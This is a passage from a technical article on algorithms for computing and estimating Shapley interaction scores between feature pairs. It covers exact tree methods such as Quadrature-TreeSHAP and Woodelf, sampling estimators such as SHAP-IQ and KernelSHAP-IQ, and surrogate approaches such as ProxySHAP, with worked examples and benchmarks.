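There are no other features, so the SII is also 2. Each feature adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 3. In the SHAP matrix, each main effect is 2 and each of the two off-diagonal entries is 1. Running unfamiliar software on this tree shows whether it halves the score, in which case it returns 1 for the pair instead of 2.

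### One feature at a time

The first exact algorithm, by Lundberg and colleagues, applies the recursive axiom directly. It computes feature i's contribution with feature j always known, then subtracts i's contribution with j always removed. In the two-split tree, the first feature contributes 8 − 4 = 4 when the second is known and 4 − 2 = 2 when it is removed, so the difference is again 2.

This approach needs a fast way to compute contributions. Working through every coalition separately takes time proportional to 2^n for n features. Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm instead sends all coalitions down the tree together. At each node, it records the proportion of coalitions of each size that reach it. It keeps the sizes separate because the Shapley weights depend on them. For each feature on the path to a leaf, it removes that feature from the record to calculate how much the leaf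 adds to the feature's contribution.

For T trees with L leaves and depth D, computing all contributions takes time proportional to T × L × D². This took 0.08 seconds for an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. Computing all pairs repeats the calculation for each of the n features, so the time becomes proportional to T × n × L × D². At the same speed, two runs for each of the 100 features would take 16 seconds.

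Much of this work is unnecessary, since a tree of depth 6 may use only a few dozen of several hundred features. In a benchmark by Wettenstein and colleagues, computing pair scores for a small model with 784 features took over 3,000 times as long per prediction as computing individual features' contributions.

GPUTreeSHAP, which Mitchell, Frank and Holmes published in 2022, spreads the work over the threads of a graphics processor. It cuts the trees into root-to-leaf paths and groups the paths so that all threads stay busy. For a 1,000-tree model that predicts income from census data, it scored all pairs for 100 predictions in 3.1 seconds, while TreeSHAP took 32.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. It can't handle trees deeper than 32 levels.

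*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presents TreeSHAP-IQ, which computes all the scores in a single pass through each tree. It represents each leaf as a polynomial whose coefficients serve the same purpose as TreeSHAP's records for each coalition size. Changing the weights on the coefficients produces other scores, including Shapley-Taylor and Banzhaf, and the method also works for triples and larger sets. For one house in California, latitude made a positive contribution to the predicted price. TreeSHAP-IQ showed that most of this contribution came from the interaction of latitude with longitude, so the exact location mattered more than latitude alone.

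For pairs, the running time of TreeSHAP-IQ still grows with the number of features, and its memory use grows with the number of pairs times the square of the tree depth. It was about 10,000 times faster than a naive computation on a credit data set with 20 features, but no faster on the California data, which have only eight.

### Averaging over the participation probability

Wettenstein and colleagues' Quadrature-TreeSHAP doesn't need to keep track of coalition sizes. Instead, it averages over the probability p that each other feature is known, which for SII runs evenly from 0 to 1, as in the earlier comparison of scores. The calculation has four steps:

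1. Choose a value of p. Another feature m on the path is known with probability p, so its average factor is (1 − p) × w(m) + p × k(m).
2. Multiply the leaf's value by the two brackets for i and j and by the average factors of all other features on the path. Because the features are known or removed independently of one another, this gives the leaf's average pair difference at that p.
3. Integrate the result over p from 0 to 1.
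4. Add up the results for all leaves whose paths contain both features.

To see how this works, suppose the two-split tree has a third even split and returns 8 only if all three conditions hold. For the first two features, the second step gives

8 × 1/2 × 1/2 × [(1 − p)/2 + p] = 1 + p

The pair difference is 1 if the third feature is removed (p = 0) and 2 if it is known (p = 1). The pair's SII is the integral of 1 + p from 0 to 1, which is 1.5. With a fourth even split, the polynomial becomes (1 + p)²/2, and its integral is 7/6, or about 1.167.

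Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard numerical method, can integrate such polynomials without needing their coefficients. It evaluates the polynomial at a few fixed points and takes a weighted average. With m points, it is exact for polynomials of degree up to 2m − 1. For the tree with four splits, a single point at p = 0.5 gives 1.125, which is slightly too low. Two points, at about 0.21 and 0.79, give the exact value, 7/6.

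Quadrature-TreeSHAP always uses eight points, so it is exact for polynomials up to degree 15. If a path contains d different features, the polynomial for a pair has degree at most d − 2, because the two features of the pair no longer depend on p. Eight points are therefore exact for paths with up to 17 different features. Longer paths introduce an error, but it should be smaller than the rounding error of XGBoost's single-precision output, which is roughly one part in ten million.

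Wettenstein and colleagues tested this on image-classification models with increasingly deep trees. The deepest model had 52 levels and up to 48 different features on a path. They checked how closely the contributions added up to the prediction, and found that six points were accurate enough and more than eight gave no practical improvement. On nine models, including the deepest, the contributions also matched those from TreeGrad-Shap to within 2 × 10⁻¹¹. TreeGrad-Shap uses as many points as exactness requires (26 for the deepest model). Both tests covered only contributions, but pair scores should be at least as accurate because a pair's polynomial has a lower degree than a single feature's.

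TreeSHAP became unstable in the same test once the trees were deeper than 32 levels. It adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, which magnifies rounding errors. Quadrature-TreeSHAP avoids this by multiplying positive factors at each of the eight points. TreeSHAP-IQ may also be unstable, since it stores its polynomials in the same form as Linear TreeSHAP, an earlier method for computing contributions. Wettenstein and colleagues describe Linear TreeSHAP as numerically unstable.

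The new algorithm is also faster because it goes through each tree only once, keeping eight numbers as it goes, one for each value of p. At each split, it updates only the pairs of that split's feature and a feature higher on the same path. The time for one tree is proportional to the number of nodes times d, regardless of the number of features in the data.

### Benchmarks and availability

Wettenstein and colleagues timed the algorithm on 12 XGBoost models, three for each of four data sets. These are the times for all pair scores of 100 predictions on an ordinary processor, using the model with the most trees for each data set:

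| Data set | Features | Trees | TreeSHAP, seconds | Quadrature-TreeSHAP, seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 1,000 | 59.6 | 15.7 | 3.8 |
| Census income | 14 | 1,000 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 13 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 8,000 | 2.8 | 0.05 | 58 |
| Fashion-MNIST (images) | 784 | 10,000 | over 600 | 12.9 | over 46 |

The published speedup range of 3.8 to 58 leaves out two of the 12 models because TreeSHAP didn't finish within ten minutes on them. The median speedup for the other ten was about 13. The speedups above 50 came from two forest-cover models whose trees had only two to four leaves on average. On such trees, TreeSHAP probably spends most of its time repeating the calculation for features that the tree doesn't use. On a graphics processor, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was faster than GPUTreeSHAP on 8 of the 11 models that both could handle, and took up to 2.3 times as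 long on the other three.

With hundreds of features, even storing the results is difficult. Fashion-MNIST has ten classes, so the SHAP matrices for 100 predictions contain more than 600 million numbers. Someone who only wants a ranking can explain a few predictions at a time and keep just the strongest pairs from each matrix.

The algorithm is available in released versions of XGBoost. The *3.3.0* release notes (June 2026) list it as the new TreeSHAP implementation and also list exact pair scores for models that predict several targets with the same trees. XGBoost (2026) credits the paper by Wettenstein and colleagues in its release announcement. The newest version is 3.4.1, from August 14. According to the *3.4.1 Patch Release* notes (2026), version 3.4.0 extended the range of depths in the GPU implementation.

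Users don't have to change their code, because the existing option for interaction values, `pred_interactions=True`, now runs the new algorithm. The Python package SHAP also runs it for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, since it calls XGBoost's own code for these. For triples, Wettenstein and colleagues have only a slower Python version, though it was 19 to 26 times faster than TreeSHAP-IQ.

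### Exact scores with background data

All of these pair scores use path-dependent filling, but audits call for background data. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) presents Woodelf, a fast method for this case that turns every leaf into a logical condition.

In their example, the path to a leaf with value 4 requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. The input has the values 35, 60 and 200, and a background row has 60, 80 and 180. A mixture of the two reaches the leaf only if the age comes from the input and the sugar level from the background row. Cholesterol passes either way. In the terms of the game, the leaf counts only when age is known and sugar is removed, so its pair difference for age and sugar is

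0 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −4

If the condition also required a third feature to be known, the pair difference would be −4 with that feature known and 0 with it removed. The SII would be −2. Nadel and Wettenstein have simple formulas for conditions of any length, so they don't need to go through the coalitions. (They define the pair score without the halving used in the SHAP matrix.)

Applying these formulas to every combination of prediction and background row would still take too long for large data sets. Woodelf avoids this by grouping the background rows by which of a path's tests they pass. Rows with the same pattern of passes and failures have the same effect, and a path with six splits has at most 64 patterns, however many background rows there are. Woodelf counts the rows with each pattern and calculates in advance what the path's leaf adds to the score for every pattern the input could have.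 Explaining a prediction then mostly involves looking up stored values. Replacing the row counts with the tree's training counts gives path-dependent scores.

On a network intrusion data set, Woodelf computed pair scores for almost three million predictions using 4.9 million background rows. This took 262 seconds on a CPU and 19 seconds on a GPU. PLTreeSHAP, the fastest earlier method for this task, would have taken an estimated 105 minutes. The comparison is only approximate, because Nadel and Wettenstein extrapolated that time from 10,000 predictions and ran PLTreeSHAP on a model trained with different software.

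The preparation limits Woodelf. At each split, the condition can require the feature to be known, require it to be removed or leave it open, so a path with D splits has up to 3^D cases, which is 729 for depth 6 and more than 14 million for depth 15. According to *WOODELF-HD* (2026), Woodelf runs out of memory beyond depth 15 on a machine with 50 GB. An improved version, whose preparation grows with 2^D instead of 3^D, reached depth 21 when computing contributions. Trees this deep occur in practice, since the popular boosting program LightGBM sets no depth limit by default. Nadel and Wettenstein acknowledge that older methods may be faster for small data sets, because the preparation takes as long for one prediction as for a million.

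### Choosing an algorithm

In this table, n is the number of features, L the number of leaves in a tree, D its depth and d the largest number of different features on any path.

| Algorithm | Removal rule for pair scores | Work per tree and prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | path-dependent | n × L × D² | many features, very deep trees |
| GPUTreeSHAP | path-dependent | spread over many threads | trees deeper than 32 levels |
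| TreeSHAP-IQ | path-dependent, or background one row at a time | n × L × D | many features, memory |
| Woodelf | path-dependent or background | L × D², after preparation of L × 3^D × D² | deep trees, few predictions |
| Quadrature-TreeSHAP | path-dependent | L × d | no background data |

GPUTreeSHAP and the SHAP package can also use background data to compute contributions, but not pair scores. None of the five handles conditional filling, because the chance that a removed feature passes its test would then depend on the known values, and a leaf would no longer be a simple product.

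The built-in pair scores are the obvious choice for a first look at an XGBoost model. Woodelf is suited to computing background scores for many predictions from trees of moderate depth. If the trees are too deep for that, or there is only one prediction to explain, the built-in scores can still provide a generous list of candidates to rescore with background data. Pairs that never share a path can safely be left out because they score zero under both rules. Other pairs can have a small path-dependent score but a larger background score, so a list of ten pairs should start from considerably more than ten candidates.

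## Estimating pairs by sampling the model

The tree algorithms compute pair scores from the trees' splits. A neural network has no splits, and a model behind a web service can't be inspected, so their pair scores have to come from running them on chosen inputs. With 16 features there are 65,536 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them if the model is fast. With 30 there are over a billion, so the scores have to be estimated from a sample of coalitions, whose size is called the budget.

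### Sampling pair differences directly

The plainest method takes one pair at a time:

1. Draw a context size evenly from 0 to n − 2, then draw that many of the other features at random.
2. Draw a background row to fill in the removed values.
3. Run the model with both members of the pair known, with each one alone, and with neither.
4. Record the pair difference, repeat, and average.

SII gives every context size the same total weight, so drawing the size uniformly makes the average unbiased. Additive pairs still score exactly zero because all four runs use the same background row.

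Direct sampling is good for measuring a few pairs precisely, but it takes too many model runs to be a good way of finding them. For a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, a pair difference can be anything from −2 to 2. In the worst case, it takes about 265,000 contexts, or over a million model runs, to be 99% sure of getting within 0.01 of one pair's SII. Most pairs need far fewer. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 660 contexts are enough. But estimating all 435 pairs of 30 features would still take more than a million runs.

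### Neighbours in a random order

Permutation sampling gets more information from each run. SII is the average pair difference when i and j are treated as a single unit that joins in a random order with the other features. In an ordinary random order, any two adjacent features can be treated as such a unit, so each order gives one pair difference for every adjacent pair.

With 30 features, one order covers 29 pairs of neighbouring features and needs 60 coalitions. Adding the features one by one gives 31 of these, and the other 29 come from adding the second feature of each pair without the first. The empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each further order needs only 58 new coalitions, or two per pair difference instead of four.

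It takes 15 orders to get one sample per pair on average, and the samples are unevenly spread. After 15 orders, about 36% of the pairs have never been neighbours and have no estimate at all. Kolpaczki, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *SVARM-IQ*, name these few updates per order as the method's weakness. (Anyone coding it should average only over the orders in which the pair are neighbours. The formula in the papers on SHAP-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ averages over all orders, which taken literally gives 2/n of the SII.)

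### Reusing the samples drawn for contributions

The samples that Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew in 2010 to estimate contributions are also enough to estimate the pair scores. They don't give the rule for doing this, but it follows from the Shapley and SII formulas in a few lines.

Each sample is the change in the output when i joins in a random order. The SII of i and j compares i's change when j is known with its change when j is removed, over all contexts of other features. A context of s features gets the same weight in both cases:

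s! × (n − s − 2)! / (n − 1)!

Random orders don't produce the two cases equally often, though. The probability that i joins right after this context and j is (s + 1)! × (n − s − 2)! / n!. The probability that it joins right after the context alone, with j still to come, is s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!. Dividing the required weight by these probabilities gives the correction:

- If j came before i, multiply the change by n/(s + 1).
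- If j came after i, multiply it by n/(n − s − 1).

The SII is the average of the first kind of term minus the average of the second. Both averages run over all orders, so an order counts as zero in the average it doesn't belong to. The weight in each term is n divided by the number of features on the same side of i as j. That number is s + 1 in the first case, where j comes before i, and n − s − 1 in the second, where j comes after i.

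In the two-feature example from the first section, the first feature adds 4 when it joins first and 7 when it joins second. Both weights are 2, and each case makes up half of the orders. The SII is therefore (2 × 7)/2 − (2 × 4)/2 = 3, which equals the pair difference.

The weights also remove the false partner from the section on screening, where i had a joint dividend of 1 with k and none with j. Comparing plain averages gave 1/3 for j. Here are the weighted terms for all six orders:

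| Order | Change in i | Term for j | Term for k |
|---|---|---|---|
| i, j, k | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| i, k, j | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| j, i, k | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k, i, j | 1 | −3 | 3 |
| j, k, i | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| k, j, i | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

This requires no further model runs, provided the software stored the order with each change and not just the running average. Adding 30 features one by one gives 30 changes from 31 coalitions, and each change updates 29 pairs. Every pair gets two updates per order, one from each of its members, whereas permutation sampling would have reached 29 of the 435 pairs.

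The weights make these estimates noisy. With 30 features, the weight is 30 when j is alone on its side of i. That happens only about once in 435 orders, but the change in output is then multiplied by 30. Even a feature that has no interactions and always adds 4 to the output gets a typical pair score of about ±0.36 after 1,000 samples, although its terms for any partner average out to zero in the long run.

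The remedy is to use every order backwards as well, with the same background row. Reversing an order puts j on the other side of i with the same companions, so the weight keeps its size and changes its sign. The two terms add up to the weight times the difference between the two changes, which is exactly zero for an additive feature. (If the stored samples have no reversed orders, subtracting i's contribution from each of its changes does much the same, though with background data some noise remains.)

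Pairing each sampled order with its reverse also improves the estimated contributions. *Shapley Values*, a 2025 paper on paired sampling, proves that this makes them exact as long as no interaction involves more than two features. A pair's dividend goes to i in one direction and to j in the other, so each gets half when the two are averaged. The paper also suggests using the covariances of the sampled contributions to look for clusters of interacting features. For pairs, this works only before the two directions are averaged, since contributions that are exact in every sample have zero covariance.

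One of the 2010 method's test data sets, on the ionosphere, has 34 features, and the sampled changes for the most variable feature value had a variance of 0.20. At that variance, estimating a contribution to within 0.01 with 99% confidence takes about 13,000 samples. If the changes don't depend on where in the order i joins, the weights for a pair score multiply the variance by about 8.4, so the same precision takes around 110,000 samples. (The factor grows slowly, to 10.5 for 100 features.) In one experiment, Štrumbelj and Kononenko drew 50,000 samples per feature, which by this estimate would have put such a pair score within 0.015 of its true value with the same confidence.

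A feature's SII scores with all its partners add up to the difference computed in the screening test, so the estimates can be checked with little compute. If the sum of a feature's estimated scores is far from that difference, the estimates need more samples.

### SHAP-IQ: every coalition updates every pair

The estimator SHAP-IQ, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in 2023, gives up on pair differences and works with single coalitions. One can multiply out the SII formula and collect the terms for each coalition T:

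SII(i, j) = sum over all T of ± [ (t − k)! × (n − t + k − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × v(T)

Here t is the size of T, and k is the number of the pair's members in T. The sign is plus if T contains both or neither of them and minus if it contains one. The worth v(T) is the same for every pair and only the sign and weight change, so evaluating one coalition updates the estimates for all 435 pairs.

SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, divides each term by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results. If the budget would be expected to produce more samples of some size than there are coalitions of that size, it evaluates all of them instead. This covers the smallest and largest coalitions, which have the most extreme weights. With 30 features and every size equally likely, a coalition of 15 features gets a weight of about 4, while the coalition containing only i and j gets 465.

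The estimates are unbiased and converge to the true scores as the number of sampled coalitions, K, grows. The probability of an error above ε is at most the variance of a single term divided by Kε². One can estimate that variance from the same sample.

The variance tends to be large, however. A coalition's worth reflects all its members, so most of it has nothing to do with a given pair. All of it still enters the pair's estimate, and the unrelated part cancels only on average. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes the same trade-off for contributions. The variance depends on the squared change between neighbouring coalitions if each sample is used for one feature, and on the squared worth if it is used for all of them. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026)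 gives a bound on the variance that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, n, for contributions but in proportion to n for pairs.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested SHAP-IQ on a language model that rates film reviews, using 50 reviews of 14 tokens (words or parts of words) and budgets of up to 16,384 coalitions. SHAP-IQ had smaller errors than permutation sampling and found more of the ten strongest pairs. A version that used only the exactly evaluated small and large coalitions, with no random sampling, did surprisingly well. The test was small, though, since 14 tokens have only 16,384 coalitions and the largest budget was enough for an exact calculation.

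### SVARM-IQ: separate averages

SVARM-IQ also lets every coalition update every pair, but it sorts the coalitions before averaging. For each pair, it groups them by the number of other features they contain and by which members of the pair are present: both, only i, only j, or neither. With 30 features this makes 116 groups per pair. The procedure is:

1. Evaluate all of the smallest and largest coalitions, as in SHAP-IQ.
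2. Draw a size at random, then a coalition of that size, and evaluate it once.
3. For each pair, find the one group to which the coalition belongs and update that group's average.
4. When the budget runs out, take "both − only i − only j + neither" for each number of other features, and average the results over all those numbers.

The sorting helps, for example, in a game where a coalition's worth depends only on its size. All coalitions in a group then have the same worth, so one sample per group gives the exact SII. SHAP-IQ would still add and subtract the worths of coalitions of different sizes, and would need more samples for them to cancel.

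The estimates are unbiased if every group has at least one sample. Kolpaczki and colleagues also show that the expected squared error of a pair's estimated SII is at most twice the sum of the variances within the pair's groups, divided by the number of coalitions drawn at random. More features mean more groups, so this bound also grows with n, but it depends on how much the worth varies within each group, not on how large the worth is.

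One test involved explaining how a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images, recognises two Labradors in a photograph cut into 16 patches. With 5,000 of the 65,536 coalitions, or 7.6%, SVARM-IQ's scores were hard to tell from the exact ones by eye, while permutation sampling's were visibly off. Patches showing different parts of a face, such as eyes and mouth, had positive pair scores, but patches that both showed eyes had negative ones because the second pair of eyes added little. This test used only one image, but SVARM-IQ also beat SHAP-IQ and permutation sampling in repeated runs on the transformer and on the language model.

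### KernelSHAP-IQ: pairs from a regression

In the same paper, a regression for Faith-Shap scores was more accurate than SVARM-IQ on an image classifier. Nobody then knew whether a regression could produce SII too. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, proved that it can, for pairs in games with at least four features. Their method fits the game in two steps:

1. Find the contributions whose sum over each coalition comes closest to its worth. This is Kernel SHAP, with a weight of 1/C(n − 2, t − 1) for a coalition of size t, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.
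2. Subtract the fitted sums from the worths. Then find the pair scores that best reproduce the remainders, where the fitted remainder of a coalition is minus half the total score of all pairs with exactly one member in it. The weight is now 1/C(n − 4, t − 2), and a very large number for coalitions that contain or lack at most one feature.

The minus half comes from the SHAP matrix. A feature's contribution includes half of each of its pair scores, which should not be counted when the other feature in the pair is missing. In the two-feature example, the contributions are 5.5 and 4.5, but the features are worth 4 and 3 on their own. Both remainders are −1.5, which is minus half the pair score of 3. With both features known, the remainder is zero.

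Anyone who has stored the coalitions and worths from a Kernel SHAP run has already done the first step and can go straight to the second. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that Kernel SHAP, when it evaluates every coalition together with its complement, returns the same contributions as a regression that includes all the pair terms. This is another reason to think these samples hold information about pairs.

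The second step, however, fits one unknown per pair, so it has no unique solution with fewer coalitions than pairs, which number 435 for 30 features. Adding a coalition's complement doesn't help meet this minimum, because both separate the members of the same pairs and so give equations with the same left-hand side. Evaluating every coalition with its complement therefore takes at least 870 coalitions for 30 features and 9,900 for 100. With 1,000 features, the matrix for solving the regression would take up about two terabytes.

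If no interaction involves more than two features, a regression with enough pairs of complementary coalitions recovers the pair scores exactly. When larger interactions exist, KernelSHAP-IQ has no error bound for a given budget and is only proven to match the SII when all coalitions are used.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tried fitting contributions and pairs in a single regression with the Kernel SHAP weights. They call this version inconsistent because it doesn't converge to the SII, but with small budgets it was often the more accurate of the two. Its pair scores converge to Faith-Shap's instead, because it fits the same formula with the same weights. The SII and Faith-Shap agree unless interactions involve four or more features, and the difference will often not matter for a ranking.

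On a bicycle rental model with 12 features and a housing model with 8, both versions clearly beat permutation sampling, SHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ. On the language model with 14 tokens, KernelSHAP-IQ and SVARM-IQ tied for the best results. In one review, "forget" had a negative score by itself, but its pair score with "never" was strongly positive.

### Which estimator to use

The estimators differ in how many pairs a coalition serves and in what disturbs the result. For 30 features:

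| Estimator | Pair estimates updated per new coalition | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1/4 | variation in the pair's own differences |
| Permutation sampling | 1/2 | the same, and few samples per pair |
| Reused contribution samples | 29 | the feature's interactions with others, times large weights |
| SHAP-IQ | 435 | size of the coalitions' worths |
| SVARM-IQ | 435 | variation among coalitions in a group |
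| KernelSHAP-IQ | 435, fitted jointly | interactions among three or more features |

Muschalik and colleagues compared the published methods on 100 games from different uses of Shapley values. Regressions such as KernelSHAP-IQ were best at explaining single predictions. SVARM-IQ and its counterpart for contributions were best where the players are training examples or the members of an ensemble. In those games, the result depends strongly on the number of players, and grouping by size removes that part of the variation. Permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ ranked in the middle.

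The regressions lost accuracy when large sets dominated a game. That probably explains why SHAP-IQ unexpectedly beat the Faith-Shap regression in the SHAP-IQ paper's synthetic games with 30 features. Those games consisted of 50 dividends for sets of random size, so a typical dividend belonged to a set of about 15 features, whereas sets that large seldom dominate in trained models.

More recent work replaces all of these estimators with fitted models. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) fits a model to the sampled coalitions. On graphs with up to 20 nodes and a budget of 500, it reports a higher median accuracy than permutation sampling and SHAP-IQ, with a spread three to five times smaller. Thies and colleagues also get better results with fitted models, in a comparison that includes SVARM-IQ and KernelSHAP-IQ. Neither they nor Muschalik and colleagues tested reusing contribution samples, so the accuracy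 of that approach on real models is an open question.

For a single prediction with up to about 16 features, exact calculation is the simplest choice if the model is fast. With a few dozen features, KernelSHAP-IQ is the best of the methods in the table, and screening the features first greatly reduces the number of coalitions it needs. In the housing example, the regression needs at least 1,560 coalitions, in complementary couples, for the 40 features kept by screening, compared with over 50,000 for all 226. Reused contribution samples can propose candidate pairs without further model evaluations. Direct sampling can then measure the few pairs that matter, using fresh coalitions so that chance errors in the first round don't carry over into the estimates.

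## Using sparse and surrogate models to find the strong pairs

The sampling estimators devote as much computation to pairs that hardly interact as to the strongest ones. But with 1,000 features, only about 170 bits are enough to identify the ten strongest of the 499,500 pairs. If only a few interactions are strong, a compact model fitted to a modest number of coalitions may find them.

This sparsity assumption is about the model being explained, and it can be wrong. Oh's housing models fit it fairly well, since only a minority of their features interacted, but Bordt and von Luxburg's random forest does not. Nearly every pair of features in a fitted model interacts at least slightly, so "sparse" can only mean a few strong interactions among many weak ones. If 10 of 435 pairs have a dividend of 1 and the other 425 have 0.1, the weak pairs together account for 30% of the sum of squared dividends,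 which a sparse model has to treat as noise.

### GEM-FIX: a regression on all dividends

GEM-FIX, which Mohammadi, Tiddi and Ten Teije introduced in *Unlocking the Game* (2025), fits the dividends of all sets at once. These far outnumber the sampled coalitions (2,000, say), so countless solutions fit the sample. GEM-FIX picks the one with the smallest sum of squared dividends, apart from a small tolerance for misfit. In this solution, every sampled coalition S has one number α(S), and the dividend of a set W is the sum of α(S) over all sampled coalitions that contain W. That leaves 2,000 unknowns. The procedure is:

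1. Sample coalitions as Kernel SHAP does, and run the model on them.
2. For every two sampled coalitions, compute 2^c − 1, where c is the number of features they share. This is the number of nonempty sets inside both.
3. Solve the linear system with these coefficients for the α values.
4. To get a sparse solution, fit the α values again with a penalty on their absolute size, which sets many of them to zero.
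5. Start with the coalition that has the largest α, add its α to the dividend of every set inside it, and continue down the list until the time runs out.

In the two-feature example from the first section, the single features have worths of 4 and 3, and the two together have a worth of 10. The α values are 1, 0 and 3. The first feature's dividend is 1 + 3 = 4, the second's is 0 + 3 = 3, and the pair's is 3, all of which are correct.

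If the sample contains only the full coalition, its α and all three dividends equal 10/3. When the method can't attribute an effect to one set, it splits the effect equally among all the sets that could have caused it, so the answer is not sparse. The penalty in step 4 works against this, but it acts on coalitions rather than pairs, so a single coalition of 15 features with a nonzero α still adds that α to all 105 pairs inside it.

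Other α values can cancel these unwanted dividends. But for one pair to be the only set with a nonzero dividend, the sample must include three coalitions: the pair and each of its members alone. With those three worths, subtraction already gives the pair's dividend. GEM-FIX can still rank the right pair first from other coalitions, but its estimate will be imprecise.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the detection of interactions on 120 synthetic data sets, each with two pairs, two triples and two groups of four planted in it:

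| Size of the set | Planted | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 240 | 236 | 43 |
| 3 | 240 | 228 | 32 |
| 4 | 240 | 160 | 19 |

The paper also gives a mean of 0.09 false pairs per data set, which would make 11 false alarms, not 43. Many of the false pairs lay inside a planted triple that overlapped a planted pair, so they belonged to a real interaction. The test counted everything above a threshold of 0.001 as found and did not check whether the strongest interactions ranked first.

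Mohammadi and colleagues explained a BERT sentiment classifier's predictions for 50 film or product reviews from each of three data sets, then masked the words with the smallest contributions. The predictions changed least when GEM-FIX had chosen the words. This is evidence for the contributions it calculates, especially since it took about as long as Kernel SHAP, but the experiment doesn't test interactions. They concede that listing the interactions is slow when there are many, and that the method doesn't specify how many coalitions to sample.

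### SPEX and ProxySPEX: Fourier coefficients

SPEX, a method for large language models that Kang, Butler and colleagues published in 2025, looks for sparsity in Fourier coefficients instead. Every set of features W has a Fourier coefficient. A coalition's value is the sum of all these coefficients, each with a plus sign if the coalition contains an even number of W's members and a minus sign if the number is odd. A pair's coefficient is a quarter of its Banzhaf score.

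How sparse a game looks depends on the basis used to represent it. A game that is worth 1 when ten particular features are all known, and 0 otherwise, has one nonzero dividend but 1,024 nonzero Fourier coefficients. A game that changes sign whenever one of the ten features is added has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, apart from a constant, but 1,023 nonzero dividends.

If a game has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient, for an unknown set W, running the model once with no features known and once with each feature known alone reveals W. The output changes sign from the first run only when the known feature belongs to W, so with 1,000 features, 1,001 coalitions are enough to identify W among 2^1000 sets. Real games have several strong coefficients, whose contributions add together in the output. Sparse Fourier recovery therefore samples coalitions in patterns that sort the coefficients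 into groups, most of which contain at most one strong coefficient.

ProxySPEX, also from 2025, needs far fewer model runs than SPEX because it leaves the search to boosted trees. Thies and colleagues describe its steps:

1. Sample coalitions and run the model on them.
2. Train boosted trees to predict a coalition's worth from which features are known.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, and keep the smallest group of coefficients that holds at least 95% of their total squared size.
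4. Optionally, fit the remaining coefficients to the sampled worths again.
5. Convert them into SII or another score.

The third step keeps the calculation manageable, since a tree of depth 6 can have about 4,000 coefficients, but it can drop pairs with large joint effects. Suppose ten features each change the output by 2 on average, and two of them also have a joint effect of 2. A single feature's coefficient is half its average effect, and a pair's is a quarter of its joint effect, so the ten features have coefficients of size 1 and the pair has one of size 0.5. The squared coefficients add up to 10.25, and the pair contributes 0.25 of that, or 2.4%. ProxySPEX would drop the pair, although its joint effect is as large as any single feature's effect.

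A higher cutoff helps but slows the calculation. For an insurance data set with 85 features, even a cutoff of 99.9% discarded more than 48% of the coefficients and hardly improved the scores.

### ProxySHAP: exact scores from an approximate model

ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also trains trees on sampled coalitions but reads the pair scores directly from their leaves. It has four steps:

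1. Draw coalitions with sizes spread evenly from 0 to n, without repeats, and run the model on them.
2. Train an XGBoost model to predict the worth of a coalition. Its inputs are n yes/no values that record which features are known.
3. Compute every pair's exact SII in this surrogate.
4. Subtract the surrogate's predictions from the sampled worths, estimate the SII of what remains with SHAP-IQ, and add it to the score from step 3.

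The third step is simple because each leaf of the surrogate is a condition on the coalition, much like the conditions in Woodelf. Some features have to be known and others removed. Take a pair on the path to a leaf with value c. If the path requires a other features to be known and b others to be removed, the leaf adds

± c / [(a + b + 1) × C(a + b, a)]

to the pair's SII. The sign is minus if the path requires one member of the pair to be known and the other removed, and plus otherwise.

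For example, suppose a leaf has the value 8 and its path requires features 1 and 2 to be known and feature 3 to be removed. For features 1 and 2, a = 0 and b = 1, so the leaf adds 8/2 = 4. This is the average of their pair difference when feature 3 is removed (8) and when it is known (0). For features 1 and 3, the leaf adds −4, because feature 3 cancels what feature 1 would have added.

Similar formulas exist for the Banzhaf, Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and chaining scores. In tests on nine data sets, computing scores from the leaves was usually 2 to more than 10,000 times as fast as computing them from Fourier coefficients, and it doesn't require dropping any coefficients.

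The fourth step relies on additivity. The game is the sum of the surrogate and its errors, so a pair's SII in the game is its SII in the surrogate plus its SII in the errors. If a pair's SII is 2 in the surrogate and 3 in the game, its SII in the errors is 1. With enough coalitions, the correction recovers this difference, and the method converges to the true scores even if the trees fit poorly.

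### When the correction hurts

SHAP-IQ estimates are noisy, and step 4 adds this noise to every pair, including those that the surrogate had correctly scored zero. By the bound of Thies and colleagues from the previous section, the variance for m sampled coalitions is at most of the order of

(largest error of the surrogate)² × n / m

for pairs. For triples, n² takes the place of n. They also give a game that reaches this order, so a cleverer proof could not improve the bound in general.

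Their exact formula shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose the trees are off by 0.1 on every coalition and the budget is 2,000. The correction then gives each pair score a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 30 features and about 0.05 with 200. With 200 features there are 19,900 pairs, and one of them will typically be off by almost 0.2 by chance, which is enough to lift it above a real interaction of 0.15 that the trees had found.

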